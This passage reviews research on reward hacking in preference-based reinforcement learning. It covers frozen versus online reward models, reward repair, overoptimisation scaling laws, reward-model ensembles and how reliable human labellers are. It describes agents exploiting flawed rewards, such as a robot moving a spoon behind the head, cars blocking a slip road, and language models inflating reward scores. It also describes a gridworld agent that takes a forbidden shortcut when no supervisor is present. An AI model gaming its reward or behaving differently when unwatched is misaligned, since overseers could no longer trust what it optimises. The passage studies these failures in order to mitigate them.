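Feeding resembles the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$. Let $d$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward depends partly on the distance $|d|$. Nearly all the recorded runs approached from the front, where $d$ and $|d|$ are the same, and the reward model learned to give higher rewards for lower values of $d$. It therefore rewarded moving the spoon behind the person's head more than reaching the mouth, and the robot moved it there.

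In Reacher, faster joint movement coincided with slightly higher reward in the recorded runs. The reward model picked up this weak correlation, and the new agent folded its arm and spun far faster than in any run the model had learned from. Tien and colleagues call features like joint speed distractors, since the true reward doesn't depend on them. Removing them from the reward model's input greatly improved the Reacher agent. It didn't help in Feeding, where the reward model needed the misleading input.

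Other changes produced worse agents without lowering the reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons. Simulated teachers that made occasional mistakes, or that skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, produced reward models at least as accurate as those from a perfect teacher, but far worse agents. Skipping uninformative pairs had helped on one of the B-Pref walking tasks, but there the labelling continued during training. With a fixed set of labels, the reward model may not learn to recognise bad runs if the teacher never compares two of them.

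A larger network did not reliably solve the problem either. Tien and colleagues compared two sizes of reward model by their distance from the true reward, where 0 means equivalent. The larger network was closer on behaviour like that in the labelled training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further away on the unlabelled behaviour that agents adopted after training on the learned rewards (0.707 against 0.598).

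The learned reward also failed when, in a separate Feeding test, the researchers removed information about the food from the reward model's input. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had all the relevant information. An agent trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time. It didn't need to see the food because the true reward already took the food into account, which the learned reward could not do.

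Itch scratching was the hardest to fix. To scratch successfully, the robot must touch the right spot, move across it and limit its force, all at once. Adding labels, enlarging the network and removing distractors did not help. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched, so a person had to define much of the goal by hand.

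Cheetah was a partial exception. With 780 labels, its reward model rated a bad agent above a good one, as in the other tasks. With 7,140 labels it rated the two about equally, and with 52,326 it rated the good agent clearly higher. The agent trained on that last model still did badly, but this time because the learning algorithm failed to find better behaviour that would have earned more predicted reward. A poor score after retraining therefore doesn't prove that the reward is bad. Comparing this result with the failures that McKinney and colleagues saw on the same body also suggests that varied labels matter, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

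Tien and colleagues tried to keep agents close to familiar behaviour by training another network to recognise unfamiliar states and subtracting a penalty for them from the reward. The agents exploited the penalty as well, and performance fell further. The researchers concluded that this penalty had failed but did not rule out others of its kind.

### What online feedback requires

These experiments removed the online feedback that optimists rely on. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when labelling had stopped. With online feedback, the game score sometimes fell temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially if the labels contained mistakes. The games and reward model design were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that continued labelling kept reward hacking from persisting.

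For a learned reward to survive training to convergence, labelling has to continue for as long as the agent trains. Ibarz and colleagues reduced the rate of labelling over time, and their schedule works out at about 53 comparisons per 100,000 steps at the start and about 5 at the end. When a program labelled the comparisons, it returned labels after every 100,000 steps. Human contractors returned them about every six hours, during which the agent took another 1.2 million steps.

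People can correct a loophole only if it also appears in the clips they see. At the final rate, they see ten clips for every 100,000 steps, so a loophole that takes up 1% of the agent's time will appear in about one clip every million steps. Brief loopholes with a large payoff are therefore the hardest to correct.

Finally, the person has to label the behaviour as bad, which they can't do if they don't see what is wrong with it. They may also want something slightly different from what the experimenters measure. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to miss the ball and get an easy hit when play restarted. More labels from the same people would have reinforced this.

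A learned reward may fail even when the labels are correct. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tested a version of the 2017 method in a gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. After 1,800 synthetic comparisons collected during training, the reward model rewarded the robot every time it entered a tomato square, and the robot stayed on one square. In the labelled comparisons, the preferred run had always had more visits to tomato squares.

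As more labels arrived, the agent's performance recovered and then fell again. Each round of labels could correct the latest mistake, but a small change in the reward could also lead the agent to a new one. Someone without access to the true reward would not know which version of the agent to keep. This system used five reward networks, as did the system that solved the problem in the two-room grid. Averaging removes errors that differ between networks, but all five had learned from the same misleading comparisons.

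The result is limited evidence against online feedback, because the method was a baseline for a new technique and the comparisons covered whole 100-step runs instead of short clips. Still, the task was far simpler than an Atari game, and its labels came from a program that knew the true reward.

### Repairing a handwritten reward

The technique that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), starts from a reward that someone has written by hand. Such rewards often get most things right and a few things badly wrong, so a small correction may take fewer labels than learning everything from scratch. PBRR keeps the handwritten reward and adds a learned correction $g$:

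$$\hat r = \hat r_{\text{proxy}} + g.$$

In each round, an agent trains on the current reward. The system compares its runs with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations, and updates the correction to reduce

$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{agree}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{disagree}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big].$$

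The first term is the usual preference loss. The second covers pairs of runs, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, that the handwritten reward ranks correctly, and discourages any change to their rewards. The third covers pairs that it ranks wrongly. Suppose it gives run A a total of 8 and run B a total of 5, but the label favours B. The system could raise B's total or lower A's. The third term penalises changes to B's reward, so the system mostly lowers A's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this because most known reward hacking comes from rewards that are too high for some behaviour. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, which lets the labels override this assumption.

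The researchers tested PBRR on the tomato gridworld and on three larger simulations that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had used to study reward hacking. In the traffic simulation, the handwritten reward was average speed, and self-driving cars maximised it by blocking a slip road so other vehicles couldn't join the motorway. In the pandemic simulation, the reward left out the political damage from lockdowns. In the glucose simulation, where the agent gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, the reward gave more weight to the cost of treatment than to the patient's health.

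With synthetic labels, PBRR matched or beat every alternative by the end of training in all four environments. After two rounds of labels, it was well ahead in three of them and level with the updated 2017 method in the traffic simulation. Those two rounds required 722 comparisons in the traffic simulation but 12,482 in the pandemic one, where each comparison covered two complete lockdown policies. At a minute each, the pandemic comparisons would take an expert 208 hours. PBRR needs a handwritten reward that contains some useful information. In the gridworld, it did not reach near-optimal performance when it started from a random network instead.

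Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then ran the test that McKinney and colleagues had called for. They froze the repaired rewards from the three larger simulations and trained new agents on them with different random seeds. The new agents came close to the best possible performance in all three. The researchers also trained these agents for longer than they had trained agents during the repair. Performance held steady in traffic and improved in the pandemic simulation, but it eventually deteriorated in glucose monitoring.

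One recommendation is to train a new agent for the same number of steps as during the repair. Developers can follow this rule without knowing the true reward. But the rule avoids the problem by stopping before convergence, and the right number of steps may change with a more efficient learning algorithm. A developer who wants a more capable agent would still have to collect more labels or accept the risk.

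### When freezing helps

New data can also make a reward model worse. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) studied agents whose observed reward becomes corrupted during training. In its version of the Reacher environment, a hidden button gave a bonus of 50 if the arm stayed beside it for 15 steps. A reward model that kept learning from the observed rewards would learn to assign high reward to staying beside the button.

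One baseline avoided this by freezing the reward model before the agent could discover the bonus, then continuing to train the agent on the frozen model's output. This reward model learned from observed numerical rewards rather than preferences, so the experiment shows how frozen rewards behave under training but provides little evidence about what a reward model can learn from comparisons.

In five of seven tasks, agents trained on the frozen reward model did as well as agents trained on the true reward. The five included altered versions of Reacher, Cheetah and Ant, where the reward model's training data came from an agent that moved at random. Freezing a reward model therefore doesn't always lead to failure, even with such data.

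The clearest failure came in a small gridworld called Absent Supervisor. The shortest path to the goal crosses a forbidden square, and the agent loses reward for using it only if a supervisor is present. The designers want the agent to avoid the square in either case. The supervisor was always present while the reward model was learning, so the data could not show whether the penalty depended on the supervisor. Afterwards the supervisor was present only half the time, and the agents' true performance collapsed, falling in nine of ten runs below the worst result from training on the true reward.

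Opryshko and colleagues' own method keeps updating the reward model but screens new experience first. When an observed reward differs from the model's prediction, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores the two copies using the current reward model and the agent's current estimates of future reward, and discards the experience if the copy that learned from it scores lower. This worked about as well as training on the true reward in all seven tasks, but the method needs initial data free of reward hacking and can't correct an error that the reward model has already learned.

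In one of the ten Ant runs, the agent exploited errors in the frozen reward model. The model's predicted total reward rose far above anything the true reward allowed, while the agent's true performance collapsed. This had little effect on the average across runs, which stayed close to that of agents trained on the true reward. But a developer who trained only one agent might have got the bad run. The impossibly high prediction would have been a warning only to someone who knew roughly how much reward a good run should earn.

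## Whether stronger optimisation makes an imperfect reward worse

A reward that works well enough for a weak agent can do harm when a more capable agent trains on it or the same agent trains for longer. Researchers have seen this with both handwritten rewards and rewards learned from comparisons, but not in every case. The outcome depends largely on whether the reward's errors affect the behaviour it scores highest, and a reward model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to that.

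### More capable agents with handwritten rewards

Pan and colleagues tested the sceptics' claim that more capable agents exploit a flawed reward more. They used their traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations, plus the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards by hand, each flawed in a known way. Some underweighted something that mattered, such as sudden acceleration. Others measured the wrong thing, such as average speed instead of journey time. One traffic proxy covered only the area where cars merge.

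For each proxy, they trained agents with networks of different sizes, the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those it fell abruptly.

| Environment | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
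| Glucose | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the traffic simulation, only networks above a certain size blocked the slip road to raise the average speed. Smaller networks slowed the motorway traffic slightly to let cars join, so tests on them alone would not have revealed the problem. In the pandemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions before hospitals filled up, which kept both illness and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also counted the political damage from imposing restrictions when the public could see no emergency.

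Whether the glucose result is a failure depends on what the patient wants. In the original version of this task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks gave more insulin, which reduced the risk but cost more overall. At the prices that Pan and colleagues used ($1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin), extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit for about every 4,200 units. A patient who could afford the insulin would probably prefer the larger network's treatment.

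Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable in three other ways, each in one environment:

- **More training steps:** In Riverraid, the true reward first rose with the proxy reward and then fell.
- **Finer actions:** Cars in the traffic simulation could control their acceleration more precisely. The proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.
- **Clearer observations:** More infection testing in the pandemic simulation also left the proxy reward about the same, while the true reward fell slightly.

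With finer actions and clearer observations, the agents switched to behaviours that earned about the same proxy reward but happened to earn less true reward.

More capable agents sometimes did better on both the proxy and the true reward. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints.

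A proxy that correlates with the true reward can still fail. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the correlation was strongly positive, even on the behaviour of fully trained agents, but reward hacking occurred. They also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent, but every detector had an AUC below 0.6 on at least one task, not much better than guessing.

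Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to be flawed, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often learned rewards fail. A handwritten reward also keeps its flaws throughout training, whereas online feedback can correct a learned one. The results are more relevant to frozen reward models, which can have the same kind of flaw without anyone designing it. The reward model used to train a robot to move a spoon behind a person's head also reflected most of the goal but left out an important part.

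### A large model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same effect with learned rewards in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking the true reward throughout training would have taken a huge number of human labels, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. The gold model also labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written prompts. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised a language model against a frozen proxy.

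They compared two ways of optimising, best-of-$n$ sampling and ordinary reinforcement learning. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. The model itself doesn't change, and a larger $n$ means stronger optimisation.

To measure how far optimisation had moved the policy $\pi$ from the original $\pi_{\text{init}}$, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each answer $y$:

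$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and $\log 2$, or about 0.69, if every answer the new policy gives is twice as likely as before. For best-of-$n$ it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand.

With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the following curves fit the gain in gold score:

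$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Broadly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the score rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several forms, so the formulas describe the data without explaining it. However, they chose the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results at 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

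Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$,

$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning,

$$\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

(In one caption, the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum best-of-$n$ score, but this is the peak's location and not its height.)

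Suppose $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.15$ for best-of-$n$. The peak is then at $d = 2$, with a gain of 0.6.

| Answers per prompt | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.50 |
| 148 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.45 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

In this example, ten answers give five-sixths of the possible gain. Increasing the number of answers from 148 to 22,000 makes the results worse, though still better than the original model's.

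### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every size of reward model, and $\beta$ fell as the size increased. Because the peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, a small drop in $\beta$ can raise it a lot. If $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta$ falls from 0.1 to 0.075, the peak moves from $d = 7.4$ to $d = 20$ and the maximum gain doubles from 0.74 to 1.5.

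More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A model that guesses has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. Training once on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and repeating them four times gave 0.684. Using 8,000 different comparisons reduced the loss to 0.655.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. Under this law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 41%, because $\log M$ doubles. Plain $\log M$ fitted the data almost as well, and it also implies sharply diminishing returns.

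Aouad and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the gain,

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, and $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Allowing more divergence stops helping once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, so developers should let the policy move further only as fast as $\log(pM)$ grows. The derivation assumes that the comparisons were collected in advance and that the rewards of different answers are independent. A comparison therefore reveals nothing about answers outside it, whereas a real reward model is useful because it generalises. In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train any policies.

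Optimists would expect collecting new labels during training to help, and the formula of Gao and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much. Suppose developers cover the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model before each one. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the gains add up, the total is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

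The peak is then $k$ times as far away and $k$ times as high. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions and noted that the result can't hold for an unlimited number of stages. But the result suggests why online feedback can work much better than a frozen reward model.

Developers can also stop early. Another common method is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty had the same effect as stopping sooner and didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. Neither method shows where the true reward peaks, so developers who can't measure that reward have to find the peak some other way, for example by asking people to judge fresh samples during training.

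The size of the language model mattered less than sceptics would predict. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a better score and gained less from optimisation, but each policy's gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. They tested only two sizes and warned that their laws might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

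### When an imperfect reward does no harm

Random error in a reward model doesn't by itself cause a decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. Gao and colleagues showed that an answer with proxy score $s$ then has an average true reward of

$$s \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

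If the noise varies as much as the true reward, the true reward rises by half as much as the proxy score. Such noise slows progress but never reverses it, so Gao and colleagues attributed the declines they saw mainly to errors on unusual answers. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep favouring longer answers well after the extra length has stopped helping.

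The decline can also be absent because the proxy's errors don't change how it ranks answers. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. All its scores are wrong, but the answer with the highest score always has the highest true reward.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that as best-of-$n$ draws more samples, the average true reward changes direction at most once, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The pattern depends on how the true reward varies with the proxy score.

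An invented example shows how much the location of a reward model's errors matters. Suppose answers have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. Reward model A ranks 99% of them correctly but gives its highest scores to the worst 1%, which are nearly worthless. Reward model B ranks the better half correctly but puts the worse half below it in random order. Given two random answers, A picks the better one about 98% of the time and B 87.5% of the time.

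| Answers per prompt | Average true reward with A | Average true reward with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

A is more accurate, but drawing more answers makes it almost certain that the sample will include one of the worst answers and that A will score it highest. B's errors never affect the final choice once the sample includes a good answer.

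Definitions of reward hacking differ on whether such errors must do damage. Under Skalse and colleagues' strict 2022 definition, a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one policy above another that is truly better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their theorem that, when an agent can choose from a sufficiently large continuous range of policies, a useful proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. This supports the sceptics, since no learned reward is likely to be that accurate. But *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that a proxy can be hackable in this sense and still produce a good agent. The proxy may misrank only one pair of policies, and training may never reach either of them.

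Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a narrower definition by Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), under which a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward but maximising it earns less true reward than a reference policy. The drop from 0.60 to 0.45 in the best-of-$n$ example would not meet this definition, because the model still does better than it did originally.

An error in the proxy reward can also slow training without causing reward hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a bad answer that the original policy gives often and the proxy scores as mediocre. Because this score is above the policy's average, training first makes the bad answer more common, and the policy may keep giving it for a long time before finding the best answer.

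### Why low error doesn't guarantee a good policy

Reward model A is accurate on average but produces a terrible policy, because the average gives little weight to behaviour that is rare in the labelled data.

If the reward's average error over the labelled behaviour is $\varepsilon$, its error on a behaviour that makes up a fraction $p$ of the examples can be as large as $\varepsilon/p$. With an average error of 0.01, the reward for a behaviour that appears once in a thousand examples can be wrong by 10.

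A guarantee is possible if every behaviour the agent can choose makes up at least a fraction $p$ of the data. The best available policy then has a predicted reward no more than $\varepsilon/p$ below its true reward. The optimised policy has a predicted reward at least as high, and its true reward is at most $\varepsilon/p$ lower than predicted. The regret, meaning the true reward lost by not having the best policy, is therefore at most

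$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{p}.$$

If an agent has ten possible behaviours, all equally common in the data, an average error of 0.01 guarantees a regret of at most 0.2. With a million behaviours the limit is 20,000, which is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1. This is a worst case, and a network that generalises well will do better, but it supports the sceptics' view that a level of accuracy safe in a small environment may not be safe in a large one.

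Aouad and colleagues describe a related theorem by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023). When the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, the usual way of fitting a reward to comparisons converges on the correct reward as data accumulate, but a policy that optimises the fitted reward can still fail. A policy that optimises a pessimistic version of the reward, which allows for uncertainty by scoring poorly covered behaviour lower, succeeds if the data cover the right behaviour well enough.

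### Ensembles of reward models

A practical way to be pessimistic is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores $R_1, \dots, R_5$ by taking the average, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average:

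$$\text{mean}(R_i) - \lambda\,\text{variance}(R_i).$$

Suppose four reward models give an answer a score of 1 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 6, while all five give a better answer 1.5. Averaging gives the first answer 2 and wrongly ranks it higher. Taking the lowest score gives it 1, and subtracting a disagreement penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$ times the variance of 4 from the average gives it 0. The better answer gets 1.5 under both of these pessimistic methods, so both rank it higher.

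The experiments covered best-of-$n$ with up to 12,500 answers, and reinforcement learning. To imitate disagreement between human labellers, Coste and colleagues ran some tests with 25% of the labels reversed. In best-of-$n$, both pessimistic methods eliminated overoptimisation, with or without reversed labels. Averaging did so only when no labels were reversed. The final scores were up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when no labels were reversed, and up to about 75% higher when 25% were.

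Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning, where the pessimistic methods reduced it but removed it only when combined with a small KL penalty. Removing it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably lowered performance. The gains from ensembles added to those from larger reward models and more data.

This is good evidence that some overoptimisation comes from accidental errors that differ between reward models. It is weaker evidence that ensembles would help with errors that all the models share, like the one in the tomato-watering gridworld.

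### What happens with larger language models

Experiments on larger language models have produced mixed results. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies with 9 billion to 200 billion parameters using reward models of fixed size. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on maths, coding and science tests shrank from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest.

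The larger models still improved, and a model that starts with better scores may have less left to gain. Hou and colleagues suspected that errors in the reward model limited the improvement, but they did not separate this from other causes. The reward model had learned from correct and incorrect solutions as well as preferences, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

Training against a 9-billion-parameter reward model raised the average score across five reasoning benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.3, and training against a 32-billion-parameter one raised it to 53.5. But on a test of general chat quality, the smaller reward model produced the better policy. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have fitted noise in the human preferences.

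Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, saw test scores decline in ByteDance models with about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters. They used different kinds of reward for different tasks. When programs checked the answers, for instance by running code, scores kept improving throughout training. When a model compared answers with a known correct solution, scores improved for about 2,800 steps. On tasks with no correct solution, where the reward depended on learned preferences, scores improved for only about 2,100 steps and then fell. The tasks also differed, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that the same policy can be optimised much further without getting worse when its reward is harder to exploit.

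Shen and colleagues added five million prompts to their original million and saw no improvement. On about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model rated the policy's answer above a reference answer that was supposed to be very good. The researchers read these answers and found that many were worse than the reference and contained patterns that inflated the score. Reward hacking tended to be more severe in answers with higher scores. The larger model's overall score in human evaluations rose from 64.4 to 67.6 when they kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest reward-model scores and started training with coding and maths.

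In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the newest study of policy size, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that the effect depends on the reward model. They trained policies with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters to write stories. Frozen language models judged which of two new stories from the current policy was better. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned in writing first. A gold model with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the judges' training labels and measured the results.

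Larger policies achieved higher gold ratings when the judges gave only a verdict. When the judges reasoned first, the largest policy reached the highest peak but also declined soonest. It peaked after about 130 steps, while a policy half its size peaked after 320 and the two smallest peaked close to the end of their 460-step runs. This fits the sceptics' prediction that more capable agents find errors faster, although Raychev and colleagues did not establish the cause. The ratings measure how good the stories were, not how much training improved them, so they neither confirm nor contradict the shrinking gains that Hou and colleagues found.

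The judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the policies trained with them reached lower peak ratings in seven of eight comparisons. Even among versions of the same reasoning judge, one that agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time.

It is less certain that people would have preferred the winning policies' stories. A different language model compared 80 pairs of stories and chose the one from the policy trained by a verdict-only judge 42 times, which is no clear advantage. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy with the higher gold rating began with the same line. The gold model rated each pair of stories separately, so it could not penalise a policy for repeating an opening across stories.

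## Whether people can judge behaviour in complex environments

In most of the experiments described so far, a program or a large model replaced human labellers. Human labellers can misread a clip, want something other than what the experimenters measure, or miss the part that matters. Where researchers have compared human labels with synthetic ones, human labels lowered performance only a little on tasks that could be judged by a simple visual rule, but much more in some games.

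### Human labels compared with synthetic ones

Ibarz and colleagues separated four reasons why a preference-trained agent might score badly. The reward model may fit the labels poorly, or the agent may fail to maximise the learned reward. When people provide the labels, they may also make mistakes or want something different from what the game's score measures. Synthetic labels rule out the last two problems, so comparing human labels with synthetic ones gives an idea of how much those problems matter.

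In the 2017 robot tasks, the difference between human and synthetic labels was small, and the written instructions help explain why. Christiano and colleagues told the contractors judging Hopper to prefer the clip in which a certain joint moved further to the right, and to use its height as a tiebreaker. On Ant, where human labels beat synthetic ones, the researchers also supplied the rule about standing upright. For Reacher and Cheetah, one of the researchers did the labelling. These tests therefore show that people can quickly apply a rule about what is visible on the screen, but they provide little evidence about whether people can judge behaviour for which nobody has written a rule.

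The backflip is better evidence because the researchers judged it by eye. OpenAI reported that its researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip, and that the resulting flip was much less elegant than the one trained with under an hour of comparisons.

The games required more understanding. A short clip often doesn't reveal what a game is about, so contractors played each game for five minutes before labelling. Human labels still failed in Qbert, perhaps because its clips were confusing. Christiano and colleagues suggested that human labels were generally weaker in Atari because of mistakes, disagreements between contractors working on the same run, and an uneven pace of labelling. The uneven pace could concentrate the labels on a narrow range of situations, but better scheduling could fix it even if people's judgement didn't improve.

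The failure in Qbert did not recur in 2018, when the agents also had demonstrations and a different learning algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues found that the reward learned from human labels in Qbert was too imprecise over 25 steps to reflect whether the agent had covered one tile or two. Over 1,000 steps it followed the game's score well, and the agent did about as well as one trained on synthetic labels.

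Across the nine games, human and synthetic labels usually gave similar results. Human labels did better in BeamRider, probably because the labellers rewarded useful intermediate steps, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Each result for human labels came from a single run.

Simple mistakes explain part of the gap. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. When the researchers added errors at similar rates to synthetic labels, performance fell only a little in most games but sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. Many labels in that game are ties, so each mistake among the rest probably matters more.

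The labellers' aims sometimes differed from the game's scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the player died, although the game's score has no penalty for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. These judgements are not necessarily errors, because someone may reasonably want a player who stays alive, in which case the game's score is the wrong measure of success. But the labellers probably didn't want a player who stays alive by doing nothing.

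Attempts to encourage progress also led to the "reward pits" that trapped agents in repetitive behaviour. For example, suppose labellers favour clips in which the agent moves towards a ladder but treat moving away from it as neutral. The reward model may then give 1 for each step towards the ladder and 0 for each step away. An agent that steps back and forth receives 1 every two steps forever, while one that reaches the ladder stops receiving rewards. If each step away had given −1, the rewards for stepping back and forth would have cancelled out. To avoid reward pits like this, labellers have to penalise lost progress as consistently as they reward progress.

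### Judging a clip by its prospects

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people compare clips by the total reward within each one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argued that people also consider what is likely to happen next. In one example, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In another clip, a car escapes a crash and only scrapes the wall. The first clip has a higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

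Their alternative is that people compare clips by regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$ and $V^*(s)$ is the total reward that the best policy would still collect from state $s$.

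Suppose each step gives a reward of -1 and the goal is five steps away, so $V^*(s_{\text{start}}) = -5$. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it.

| Clip | Total reward in the clip | Value of the final state | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | −7 | 4 |

Under the usual assumption, a person is equally likely to choose either clip. If the person compares regret instead, the same formula gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or about 98%, that they choose the clip with steps towards the goal.

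Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a gridworld and found that regret predicted them better than total reward did. Rewards learned under the regret assumption also tended to produce better policies.

They also proved that if people judge by regret, unlimited labels are enough to identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one. If people judge by total reward, this can fail, for example when runs can differ in length. A reward of −1 per step and a reward of +1 per step predict the same choices between clips of equal length, because only the difference between totals matters. But an agent in a maze would learn to reach the exit quickly under the first reward and to stay inside forever under the second. The 2017 experiments avoided this problem because their episodes did not end early.

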